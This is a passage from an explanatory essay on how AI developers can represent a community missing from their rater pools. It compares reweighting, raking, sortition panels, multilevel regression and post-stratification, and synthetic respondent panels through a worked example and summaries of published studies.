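Fulay and colleagues did find that trustees generally voted with the experts more often than delegates did on policies that most experts support, such as cutting carbon emissions. But every model already agreed with the experts on those policies by default, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the trustees were reasoning well or again drifting towards their defaults. A language model also generated the voters, so no real person could confirm that a delegate had predicted their vote or that a trustee had served their interests. All four models are now well out of date.

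A trustee for group M might keep the blunt reply because they think plain speaking will help its members in the long run. The developer could test a delegate's prediction by asking a few of M's members, but would have no comparable test of a trustee's claim to know their interests. A delegate is therefore safer when the developer wants evidence about M's views. However, a delegate needs to know what the group wants, and M's members have told pool B nothing. Whoever stands in for them has to fill the gaps with their own judgment, which makes them partly a trustee.

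People seem fairly comfortable with an AI delegate that has interviewed them first. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways. Participants joined a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent that had interviewed them to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ten-point scale sending an agent closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap.

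These agents depended on interviews, which an absent community cannot give. Anthis and colleagues also ran 1,000 discussions in which agents represented simulated people and drafted rules for AI systems. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Simulated members of M might agree just as readily, and the developer could mistake their agreement for M's. In budget discussions, agents for simulated people had more influence on the result when they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Nobody in M would be there to give its agent such instructions.

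### Matching the stand-in to the purpose

For the invented chatbot, the choices look like this:

| What the developer wants to do | What they need to know about M | Acceptable stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the company's own style rules | Nothing | Anyone who has learned the rules |
| Check a fact | Nothing about M's opinions | Anyone with the relevant knowledge, though judgments about harm need people in M's position |
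| Show the range of reasonable views | That a view exists | An outsider or a written source, if someone in M confirms the view |
| Answer as M's members would wish | What they think and how much they differ | A delegate whose predictions hold up against answers from M |
| Estimate how common a view is across the region | M's share of the population | None, if a range is precise enough |
| Estimate how common a view is within M | The share of members who hold it | A prediction tested on answers from M, with a margin of error |
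| Decide how the chatbot should treat M | What M's members would authorise | Only someone with standing to speak for M, however accurate others may be |

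## Reweighting the raters already in the pool

A developer who cannot recruit new raters can still change how much each existing rater counts. Pollsters do this routinely because the people who answer a survey rarely match the public, and some AI researchers now do it too. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of language models by human preference, whose results are adjusted for raters' age, ethnicity and politics and weighted to census figures.

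The basic technique is post-stratification, in which a researcher sorts people into population groups, called strata, after choosing the sample. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, derives the method from the rule that multiplying each group's average by the group's share of the population and adding the results gives the population's average.

$$\hat{p} = \sum_g P_g \, \bar{y}_g$$

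Here P is a group's share of the target population and ȳ is the share of its raters who accept the reply. The developer gets the same total by giving each rater a weight

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where S is the group's share of the pool. Raters from a group with half as many raters as it should have get a weight of 2.

### Pool A: ten raters who count five times each

| Group | Population share | Raters | Raters who accept | Weight | Raters after weighting | Acceptances after weighting |
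|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City majority | 60% | 700 | 560 | 0.857 | 600 | 480 |
| Rural majority | 35% | 290 | 174 | 1.207 | 350 | 210 |
| Language minority M | 5% | 10 | 4 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 738 | | 1,000 | 710 |

Weighting moves the estimate for the region from 73.8% to 71%, and the true figure is 70.5%. The remaining half-point error comes from M, because 40% of its raters accept the reply and only 30% of its members do.

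The cost is a less precise estimate. Statisticians express it as the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted raters who would give an equally precise answer. A standard formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{1{,}186.7} \approx 843$$

Reweighting widens the margin of error from about 2.7 to 3.1 percentage points, as if the developer had lost 157 raters. That loss of precision is reasonable because it cuts a 3.3-point error to half a point. But M's ten raters, 1% of the pool, now account for about a quarter of the estimate's variance, the usual measure of chance error. If one of them changes their mind, the regional figure moves by half a point, compared with less than a tenth of a point for a city rater.

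The estimate for M stays at 40%, and its margin of error is as wide as before, because all ten raters from M have the same weight. These ten people now speak for all of M on every reply that the pool judged. If several of them come from one village, the chatbot will learn that village's manners as if they were common to all of M. Pollsters often cap weights to limit this influence, but a cap brings back some of the original error. With a maximum weight of 3, M would count for about 3% of the region instead of 5%, and the estimate for the region would be 71.6%.

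To use the weights in training, the developer multiplies each comparison's effect on the reward model by its rater's weight. If accepting the blunt reply meant choosing it over a gentler one, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for the two replies would differ by 1.04 before weighting and 0.90 after. The blunt reply scores higher in both cases, so training still pushes the chatbot towards bluntness with everyone, including M's members.

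### Pool B: nobody to weight

In pool B, the formula divides M's 5% by zero because M is an empty cell, a group that exists in the target population but has no members in the pool. The developer therefore has no answers from M to reweight.

The usual solution is to merge the empty group with another. Kim, Li and Valliant (2008), in *Cell collapsing in poststratification*, describe merging as standard practice when a group has too few people or would need too large a weight. They warn that it can increase the estimate's bias and doesn't always reduce the variance. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Pew Research Center weighted combinations of traits and reduced race and Hispanic ethnicity to "white" and "nonwhite", partly to avoid combinations with nobody in them. Within those combinations, Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents could stand in for one another.

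If the developer merges M with the rural majority, the merged group makes up 40% of the region and 30% of the pool, so each rural rater gets a weight of 1.333. The regional estimate falls from 74% to 72%, closer to the true 70.5%. But the developer has assigned M the rural acceptance rate of 60%, double M's true rate. Because M is 5% of the region, this 30-point error raises the regional estimate by only 1.5 points.

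| What the developer does with M | Acceptance rate this assigns to M | Estimate for the region |
|---|---|---|
| Merges it with the rural majority | 60% | 72.0% |
| Leaves it out of the calculation | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Merges it with the city majority | 80% | 73.0% |
| (True figures) | 30% | 70.5% |

The three regional estimates lie within a point of one another, and no rating in pool B could help the developer choose between them. The effective sample size doesn't help either. It is about 955 for pool B after the merger with the rural majority and 843 for pool A, so pool B looks better by this measure even though it has nobody from M.

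### Matching one trait at a time

Post-stratification becomes impractical when the developer wants to match several traits at once, because each combination of their categories is a separate cell. Seven traits with four categories each make 16,384 cells, and a pool of 1,000 raters would leave at least 15,384 of them empty. The developer would also need to know how many people in the population belong to each cell.

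Pollsters therefore often use raking, which needs only the population's totals for each trait. Pew Research Center describes it as the most common weighting method in opinion surveys. The pollster adjusts the weights until one trait matches its target, moves on to the next trait, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. Each adjustment multiplies a group's weights by the ratio of its target share to its current share. Soler's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* multiplies men's weights by 46/53, or 0.87, because men were 53% of the blood donors in an American survey but 46% of actual donors.

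Suppose a pool of 100 raters has 40 young men, 20 older men, 10 young women and 30 older women, and the population is half male and half young. The developer reduces the men's weight and increases the women's until each group makes up 50% of the weighted pool. Young people then make up 46%, so the developer increases their weight to reach 50%, which pushes men to 52%. After three rounds of both adjustments, sex and age are each within a tenth of a percentage point of their targets.

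A weighted pool can match the population on every trait and still get the combinations of traits wrong. In this example, young men make up about 36% of the weighted pool. If they are 25% of the population, the developer has over-represented them by more than ten points, even though the pool matches the population on both traits. Similarly, a developer could match M's share of the region and the share of people over 60 using a pool that contains no elder from M.

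Both methods depend on reliable population figures. *Survey Statistics* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026) notes that researchers sometimes have to estimate these figures themselves. They would probably have to do so for a community that the census doesn't count. If M were really 8% of the region but the developer believed it was 5%, M's raters would get a weight of 5 instead of 8, and nothing in the pool would reveal the mistake.

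### When the raters are unlike the rest of their group

All weighting assumes that, within each cell, the people in the pool resemble those missing from it. Suppose that a third of M's members are fluent in the region's main language and 50% of them accept the blunt reply, while only 20% of the others do. M's overall rate is then 30%, as in the example. If the developer recruits through a website in the main language, only fluent members will sign up, and the estimate for M will be around 50% whether ten of them join or a thousand. Weighting by fluency would not help, because the cell for less fluent members would be empty.

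Polls provide some evidence of how badly this assumption can fail. Pew Research Center took more than 30,000 interviews that three companies had conducted in 2016 with people who had signed up for online surveys, and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. Before weighting, the estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. None of the weighting methods it tested reduced this below 6 points, so the best removed only about 30% of the bias.

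The choice of traits to weight on mattered more than the choice of weighting method. Adding political traits, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographics cut the average bias by a further 1.4 points. Replacing raking with a more elaborate method never cut it by more than 0.3 points. On questions about political engagement, the unweighted answers were off by 22.3 points. Weighting on demographics alone reduced that error by 2.9 points, and weighting on the political traits as well reduced it by 11.7 points in total. For ratings of a chatbot's tone, the traits that matter may be fluency or religious practice, which many rater surveys leave out.

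Larger samples made the estimates look more certain but did not make them more accurate. With raking on Pew's fuller set of traits, the average margin of error fell from 1.8 points for samples of 2,000 to 0.5 points for samples of 8,000, but the average bias was 6.3 points for both.

Errors for small groups can be larger than these averages suggest. In a later comparison, Pew Research Center found large errors for Hispanic adults and for people aged 18 to 29 in samples of online volunteers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) cites a finding that answers from certain subgroups stayed highly biased even after weighting, and notes that some of the error in such surveys comes from the answers themselves. If people give careless or false answers, weighting those answers more heavily increases the error.

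Balancing a whole sample also doesn't balance each group inside it. Soler used a survey already weighted to match American adults overall. When Soler reweighted the survey's federal employees to match the known make-up of the federal workforce, the Democrats' share of their presidential vote rose from 48% to 57%. Ten raters from M are too few for the same correction. The developer would need more of them, as well as figures on the ages, education and language use of M's members.

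PRISM and many other rater pools also consist of online volunteers, so Pew's results are a reasonable warning for AI developers, though they may not carry over exactly. Pew could measure the bias because government surveys had asked the same questions, but no official survey records how people like a chatbot to talk.

### Copying ratings to balance the training data

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pollsters' correction improves a trained model in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a constant if necessary, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each rating that many times. A developer can then use ordinary training software, even if it doesn't support weights.

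Rounding matters when the weights are close to 1. For pool A, weights of 0.857, 1.207 and 5 round to 1, 1 and 5, so the developer would copy only M's ratings and would not correct the excess of city raters. The acceptance rate in the training data would be 72.5%, compared with 71% from exact weights. If the developer multiplies the weights by 7 before rounding, they become 6, 8 and 35, and the rate is 71.2%. In both cases, all copies of M's ratings come from the same ten people.

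For their test, Eckman and colleagues took 3,000 English-language tweets that many people had already labelled as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. They simulated two types of rater, each making up half of an imaginary population. Type A raters were less likely than the original raters to call a tweet offensive and type B raters were more likely, by a margin that the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six ratings of each type per tweet. One unbalanced dataset had six A ratings and three B ratings per tweet, and another had nine A ratings and three B ratings. The PAIR dataset was the first unbalanced dataset with each B rating included twice.

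The researchers trained a text classifier on each dataset and measured its calibration. For each tweet, they compared the model's predicted probability that it was offensive with the share of the original raters who had called it offensive. The unbalanced data produced larger errors, which grew as the two types of rater disagreed more. With PAIR, errors stayed close to those from representative data. The F1 score, which measures how well a model sorts tweets into offensive and inoffensive, hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the calibration errors.

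PAIR brought no clear gain for hate speech, a label that raters applied only 16.7% of the time. Over part of the range, the models trained on unbalanced data were better calibrated than the model trained on representative data, so the comparison was unstable. When Eckman and colleagues looked only at tweets on which the original raters split fairly evenly, PAIR helped with both labels. They suspect the rarity of hate speech hid the benefit in the full test. They also generated each dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

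The simulation shows that copying works when its assumption holds. In it, raters differed only by type, the researchers knew everyone's type, and each type had at least three ratings for every tweet. Real raters differ in ways nobody has recorded, and a group like M in pool B would have no ratings to copy.

### Drawing a panel by lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies correct for unrepresentative volunteers by setting quotas for traits such as age and education, then drawing members from the volunteers by a lottery that fills the quotas. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applies this procedure to the PRISM raters, with American adults as the target population. The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its target, so a group that makes up 20%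 of the population needed between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members, from a pool of 1,394.

Many panels can satisfy such quotas. The researchers used an algorithm called LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. People from scarce groups are much more likely to be chosen. If a panel of 145 drawn from pool A had seven seats for M and 87 for the city majority, each rater from M would have a 70% chance of a seat and each city rater about 12%. In pool B, nobody could fill M's seats, so the algorithm would find no valid panel, and the developer would at least have to notice the gap before dropping the quota.

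The researchers applied the lottery to the training data in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and used only its members' comparisons, which left 5,737 of the original 57,750. For the "soft panel", they kept every rater and weighted each by their chance of selection. They proved that the soft version's training objective is the average of the hard version's over all the panels the lottery could draw.

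They fine-tuned three Llama models with DPO and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers by how well they followed a 75-clause constitution that a representative group of Americans helped write. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's version beat the version trained on all PRISM raters 61.8% of the time. The soft panel's version beat it only 52% of the time. The versions ranked in the same order for the smaller models.

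Demographic balance probably explains little of this. Both panels weight raters the same way on average, so balance can hardly explain why the hard panel did so much better than the soft one. The researchers drew only one hard panel, so its result may have been luck. Both panels also prevented raters from gaining influence by supplying more comparisons, while the model trained on the full pool did not correct for this. That difference alone could account for the soft panel's small advantage over the full-pool model.

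Another doubt about the hard panel is that only 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's United States group, while 27 belonged to the British one and 62 came from elsewhere. The researchers let the lottery draw on every country to enlarge the pool, which they disclose as a practical compromise. A retired British Protestant could fill a seat meant for a retired American Protestant, and the panel would still pass its quota check. Categories such as "Other" had no quotas, so a small community classified as "Other" in the survey was not guaranteed a seat.

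The researchers also trained a model on 230 raters whom PRISM had selected to represent the United States. The model trained on the internationally mixed panel beat it 57.6% of the time, although the constitution came from Americans. Perhaps nationality matters little for such general principles. GPT-5.2 may also have been rewarding some other quality in the answers, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

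A later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". On PRISM, the hard panel still does better than the other versions. The soft panel is more competitive when a hard panel would discard much better data. Developers therefore have to test both on their own ratings.

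A lottery among paid volunteers also lacks the authority of a citizens' assembly. The PRISM participants had agreed to take part in a study of chatbots and did not know that some of them would later represent the American public. The researchers say that demographic balance is not a complete account of democratic legitimacy.

### Inferring proportions without demographic labels

Few datasets record who the raters are, so some researchers try to protect minority preferences without that information. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that if 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a model trained in the ordinary way, only to maximise its reward, will always give the first. They propose population-proportional alignment, in which the model gives each response roughly in proportion to the share of raters who like it best.

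The comparisons don't directly reveal how many raters have each favourite, but they do set a limit. Anyone whose favourite is response *i* will choose it over every alternative, so its share of favourites cannot exceed its worst result in any pairing:

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ preferred to } j)$$

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a blunt reply to a neutral one, 74% prefer the blunt reply to a courteous one, and 60% prefer the neutral reply to the courteous one. At most 70% of raters can have the blunt reply as their favourite, at most 30% the neutral one and at most 26% the courteous one. The model then gives the replies in proportion to these limits, or about 56%, 24% and 21% of the time. Ordinary training without further constraints would produce the blunt reply every time.

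These shares are not exact, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. The method also satisfies fewer people on average. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF recommended films that people preferred to a random choice 78% of the time, but it gave some people's favourites no chance of being recommended. The most proportional version of the new method did so 60% of the time, but it gave every film a chance of at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first.

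The "population" in these calculations is whoever made the comparisons, which is a problem for M. In pool A, a reply that only M's members favoured would count for about 1% of favourites instead of 5%, and without labels the developer could not correct the figure. Pool B has no comparisons from M. If some rural raters happen to share M's taste for courtesy, the proportion of the model's replies that are courteous will roughly match the proportion of those raters in the pool. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also work without rater identities or groups. They learn several reward functions whose disagreements reflect the raters' own, which preserves dissent among participants but gives the developer no information about anyone else.

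## Borrowing from similar groups with a statistical model

Weighting leaves the estimate for M at 40% in pool A. Partial pooling changes it by combining M's few answers with a prediction based on similar groups' answers. It also gives the developer an estimate for M in pool B, where no member of M has answered.

*Multilevel linear models*, a chapter of Gelman and Hill's 2007 textbook, explains the idea by using 919 home measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, to estimate the average level in each of 85 Minnesota counties. Complete pooling uses the state average for every county, which ignores real differences between them. With no pooling, each county gets the average of its own measurements, which exaggerates the differences. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average in the state, but it had only two measurements, and small samples often produce extreme results by luck. Partial pooling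 moves each county's average towards the state's, a long way for a county with two measurements and hardly at all for one with a hundred.

An ordinary reward model uses complete pooling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard formula assumes all raters have the same underlying preferences.

### How far to move a small group

The usual formula is a precision-weighted average, where precision is 1 divided by the variance:

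$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2}\,\bar{y} + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\,m}{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}}$$

Here ȳ is the average of the group's n answers, σ² is the variance of a single answer, m is the model's prediction for the group, and τ is how far a group's true figure typically lies from its prediction.

In pool A, four of M's ten raters accept the blunt reply, so ȳ is 0.4. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the precision of the ten answers together is 10/0.24, or about 42. Suppose the model treats M as similar to the rural majority and predicts 60%. If groups typically differ from their predictions by 10 percentage points, the prediction has a precision of 1/0.1² = 100 and outweighs the ten raters. If they typically differ by 30 points, its precision is about 11 and the raters outweigh it.

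| Typical gap between a group and its prediction | Weight on M's ten raters | Estimate for M, pool A | 95% interval, pool A | Estimate for M, pool B | 95% interval, pool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 29% | 54% | 38–71% | 60% | 40–80% |
| 30 points | 79% | 44% | 17–71% | 60% | 1–100% |

M's true rate is 30%, so the ten raters' own average of 40% is closer than either pooled estimate. The estimate from pool B is 60% whatever gap the developer assumes, and only the interval changes. The interval excludes the true rate if the assumed gap is 10 points, while a 30-point gap widens it to include almost every possible answer, which accurately reflects how little pool B reveals about M.

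The size of the typical gap therefore matters. Statistical software normally estimates it from how much the groups in the data vary. That works well with 85 counties, but the developer has only two groups besides M. Stan's *Poststratification*, part of the documentation for a statistical programming language, warns that these models are hard to fit to a small number of groups without strong assumptions. In practice, the developer would be choosing the gap, and that choice would determine whether M's estimate is 54% or 44%.

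Partial pooling errs most for the most distinctive groups. If the developer assumed a 10-point gap and repeated the exercise with many different sets of ten raters from M, the estimates would average 51%, which is 21 points too high. The same procedure would average 7 points too high for a group whose true rate is 50% and have no bias for a group at 60%.

Statisticians accept some bias from pooling because it also reduces chance error. Pooling cuts the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 16 points to 8 for the group at 50%, but raises it from 14 points to 22 for M. A developer who checked the average error across many groups could find a large improvement even though pooling had made the estimate for M worse.

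This bias always makes a small group look more like the groups it borrows from. The developer would overestimate M's tolerance for bluntness, and the chatbot might then offend M's members. In pool B, the information about M's preferences comes entirely from outsiders, so M has no more say than it had through the teacher's estimate.

### From a few groups to thousands of cells

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) applies partial pooling to many traits at once, then weights the results by population counts. *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) introduced the approach with American pre-election polls. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) applied it to national polls from 1988 and 1992 and checked the estimates for each state against the election results. MRP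 did better than the models political scientists more commonly used.

Stan's documentation gives an example with four age groups, two sexes, five income brackets and 50 states, which make 2,000 cells. Most polls would leave many of them empty. The regression uses only an overall average and 61 other numbers, one for each age group, sex, income bracket and state. It adds the relevant numbers to predict the answer in any cell, including an empty one. Partial pooling keeps a few respondents from shifting a small state's number too far. The pollster then post-stratifies the cells' predictions.

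An empty combination of traits is easier to fill than an absent community. If pool A had young members of M but no elders, the model could combine its estimate for M's young members with the effect of age in the other groups. Its estimate for the elders would be wrong if age affected manners differently in M, but it would still use some evidence from M. Pool B has no evidence about how M differs from other groups, so the model uses the prediction from M's other traits. If it had no information about those traits either, it would give M the overall average.

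None of this changes the estimate for the whole region much. The city and rural majorities have hundreds of raters each, so pooling barely changes their estimates. MRP estimates the regional rate at 71.7% with M at 54%, and at 71.2% with M at 44%. Simple weighting gives 71%, and the true rate is 70.5%. As with merging cells, a good regional estimate can hide a large error about M.

### When MRP works

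In *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, Buttice and Highton (2013) tested MRP on 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 Americans. For each question, they treated all the respondents as the population, drew 200 samples of 1,500 people, and used MRP to estimate opinion in every state. They then correlated the estimates with the true state figures.

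The average correlation for a question ranged from 0.09 (almost useless) to 0.91 (excellent). The median was 0.56, and 33 of the 89 questions averaged below 0.50. MRP still usually did better than averaging each state's own respondents, because in a sample of 1,500 people, about half the states would have fewer than 20 respondents.

MRP worked well when the model included facts about each state that predicted its opinion, and when opinion differed a lot between states compared with the differences within them. In simulations, the average correlation was 0.17 when both conditions were weak, 0.61 or 0.66 when only one was strong, and 0.87 when both were. Questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cells had an average correlation of 0.81, against 0.51 for the rest. The model used each state's presidential vote and its share of evangelical Protestants and Mormons, which predict opinion on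 those subjects well.

The developer has no predictor with a comparable record for how blunt a chatbot should be, and couldn't easily find out whether they had chosen a good one. Buttice and Highton showed that researchers cannot reliably tell from a single sample whether either condition holds, so they need an argument for their predictors that doesn't depend on the sample. For M, that might be ethnographic work showing that its rules of politeness resemble those of a neighbouring people, whereas similar income or housing would be a poor reason to expect similar manners.

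Doubling the samples to 3,000 people hardly improved the estimates, but increasing them to 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75.

### A contest between ten methods

Researchers can also estimate the views of missing groups by having a language model answer survey questions as many invented people, who together make up a synthetic panel. Howard Kim (2026) compared such panels with MRP and other survey methods in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*. Kim preregistered the study, publishing the methods, measures and rules for declaring a winner before running it, but a small pilot and earlier work on the same data had already informed the predictions.

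The real answers came from 8,675 people in the 2024 wave of a Korean survey about media use. Kim divided them by sex and seven age bands into 14 cells and estimated the share of each cell that used services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid subscriptions. The main results cover six services that the survey had also asked about in 2023. Kim drew 200 samples each of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 respondents, applied each method to them, and measured the average gap between its estimates and the full survey's results.

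Four of the ten methods used neither partial pooling nor an outside source: each cell's own average, raking, a simple regression on age and sex, and a single average for everyone. Two others, MRP and a simpler model that ignored age and sex, used partial pooling. Of the remaining four, two used the 2023 survey and two used the synthetic panel. Because Kim wanted a figure for each cell, MRP's final weighting step was unnecessary, and the comparison tested only its partial pooling.

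When every cell could have respondents in the sample, MRP was more accurate than all the methods that relied on the sample alone, at every sample size. Its average error fell from 8.76 points with 50 respondents to 3.02 with 800. With 100 respondents, it was as accurate as the cells' own averages would be with about 384. Kim had predicted that the cells' own averages would match MRP's accuracy at between 200 and 400 respondents, but they were still less accurate at 800.

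In a harder test, Kim took each of the 14 cells in turn, removed all its respondents from the sample, and had each method estimate that cell from the others.

| Method | Error with 50 respondents | With 200 | With 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole sample | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Synthetic panel as a fixed prior (EXAONE) | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Synthetic panel with a bias correction (EXAONE) | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
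| MRP with the synthetic panel as a covariate (Gemini) | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Full 2023 survey | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

MRP's error fell from 11.09 to 4.59 points as the sample grew, even though none of the added respondents belonged to the missing group. If men in their twenties are missing, for example, the model can learn about that age group from women in their twenties and about the difference between the sexes from everyone else.

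The 2023 survey did best when the current sample was small, but it had 9,699 respondents. When Kim cut it to the size of the current sample, it did worse than MRP at every sample size in the test with no missing cells. A developer who already has a large, slightly outdated survey of M should use it before building a model to guess at M's views.

### Why a fixed prior cannot learn

Two language models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE, generated the synthetic panels, and Kim analysed them separately. A prior is a starting estimate that a method updates as real answers arrive. In one of the registered methods, Kim used the panel's figure for each cell as that cell's prior, with this formula:

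$$\hat{p} = \frac{y + \kappa\, p_0}{n + \kappa}$$

Here y is the number of people in the cell who use the service, n is the number of respondents in the cell, p₀ is the panel's figure, and κ is the number of respondents that figure counts as. In the invented example, suppose a panel puts M's acceptance rate at 60% and κ is 20. The estimate is (4 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 53%, in pool A and 12/20, or 60%, in pool B, the same as the panel's figure.

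When a cell has no respondents, κ cancels out and the estimate equals p₀. Adding raters from other groups can change κ but not the estimate, so the EXAONE panel's error stayed near 14.4 points however many people Kim added. Giving the missing cell the average of everyone else produced a smaller error.

Kim's other registered method treated the panel as biased. It measured the panel's errors in the cells that had respondents, fitted a straight line relating those errors to age, and used the line to correct the panel's estimate for the missing cell. This worked much better than the fixed prior, with an error of 9.5 points at 50 respondents. Its average error at that size was lower than MRP's, but not consistently enough across the samples to meet the registered standard. From 400 respondents, MRP was clearly more accurate. A slightly stronger version of MRP, which accounted for the order of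 the age bands, reduced MRP's error at 50 respondents to 9.9 points.

After the contest, Kim tried putting the panel inside MRP as a covariate, meaning one more predictor alongside age and sex:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{sex} + u_{\text{age}} + \gamma\,(s - \bar{s})$$

The left side is the log-odds of using the service, s is the panel's figure for the cell on the same scale, and s̄ is the average of s across cells. The model estimates γ, the weight on the panel, from cells that also have data from real people. If the panel overstates use in every cell but correctly shows which cells use the service more, the model can keep the pattern and correct the level. If the pattern doesn't help predict real use, γ can shrink towards zero.

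Using the Gemini panel as a covariate reduced MRP's error on missing cells by 2.75 points at 50 respondents and 0.93 at 800. The EXAONE panel reduced it by only 0.83 points at 50 respondents, although it had done better than the Gemini panel when Kim used the bias correction. So a panel's raw accuracy was a poor predictor of its value as a covariate. Kim labels these results exploratory because the method was not in the registered plan.

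### Missing teenagers and overconfident intervals

The invented people in the panel were all at least 19. The survey's youngest cell covered ages 10 to 19, and only 15.5% of its members were 19, so 19-year-olds stood in for children as young as ten. Weighting the panel could not have fixed this, because it included no one younger. On average, the EXAONE panel's estimate for this cell was 7.5 points from the figure for real 19-year-olds and 11.8 points from the figure for the whole cell. Only 75 real respondents were 19, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Kim's earlier work with the same panel had documented the mismatch, but the registered plan did not account for it. A developer who buys a synthetic panel should first check which ages, languages and regions its invented people cover.

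MRP's intervals were too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true figure 95% of the time, but MRP's did so about 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800, even when no cell was missing. When Kim used answers from 2024 to estimate media use in 2025, the rate fell from 69% with 50 respondents to 52% with 800. Extra data narrowed the intervals without removing the errors that came from the model's assumptions, so the intervals missed the true figure more often. In Buttice and Highton's earlier simulations, at least half the states had 90% intervals that contained the true figure clearly too often or too rarely.

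Some individual errors were also much larger than the averages. In the missing-cell test with small samples, MRP's worst estimate was off by almost 50 points. The fixed prior had the worst average error, but its worst estimate was off by 42 points. A developer mainly worried about badly misjudging one community might reasonably care more about the worst case than the average.

Two features of the study limit what it implies about M. The outcomes were media use, not values or preferences, and age is a more obvious predictor of who watches YouTube than anything is of who finds a chatbot rude. Kim also removed only one cell at a time, so people of the same age and the other sex always remained in the data. Pool B is more like a survey with a whole age band missing, which Kim describes as a harder test but did not run.

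### Partial pooling with preference data

Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* explains that MRP needs a separate model for every outcome, which makes it awkward to apply directly to preference data. A poll may have a few dozen questions, but PRISM's participants mostly judged answers to their own requests, so almost every response would need its own model. AI researchers therefore tend to pool information across both raters and responses.

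An early example, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), fitted multilevel models to safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people. It found strong effects for combinations of traits, such as ethnicity with gender, and Indigenous identity with education. A model that only adds up the effect of each trait would miss these. For instance, an Indigenous graduate's ratings may differ from what the separate effects of being Indigenous and being a graduate would predict.

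Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied partial pooling to individual PRISM raters instead of groups. Some people give high scores to almost everything, and some use only the middle of the slider. Raj fitted a line for each of 1,394 raters that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating:

$$\text{rating} = a_j \times \text{reward score} + b_j$$

The method then moves each rater's slope a and baseline b towards the average, with the same weights as in the precision formula. On ratings not used for fitting, the typical error was 25.5 points out of 100 with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Most of the improvement therefore came from having each person's own ratings, and pooling added a little more.

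Raj also tested whether six traits, including age, education and region, could predict a rater's line. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in baselines, so knowing someone's demographic group could not replace having their ratings. This result is about how people use a slider, though, not which responses they like. The correction changed the sizes of the scores but left the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response at 68.3%.

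Other methods borrow tastes as well as rating habits. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small set of scoring patterns that all raters share and describes each rater as a weighted mixture of them. One pattern might favour brevity and another courtesy. The patterns stay fixed when a new rater arrives, so the method only has to learn that person's weights, which takes very few comparisons. But if M's members care about a form of greeting that no earlier rater cared about, no mixture of the existing patterns can represent that preference.

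*CoPL* (2025) adapts a reward model to a new user from 8 or 16 comparisons by drawing on users with similar choices. Its 100 test users were new but spread evenly across the preference groups in the data, so the test doesn't show how the method handles a new community. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) trains on the preferences of many groups to predict those of a new group from a few examples. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes this method as using a separate module that reads the new group's examples alongside each request and response, so developers don't have to retrain the language model.

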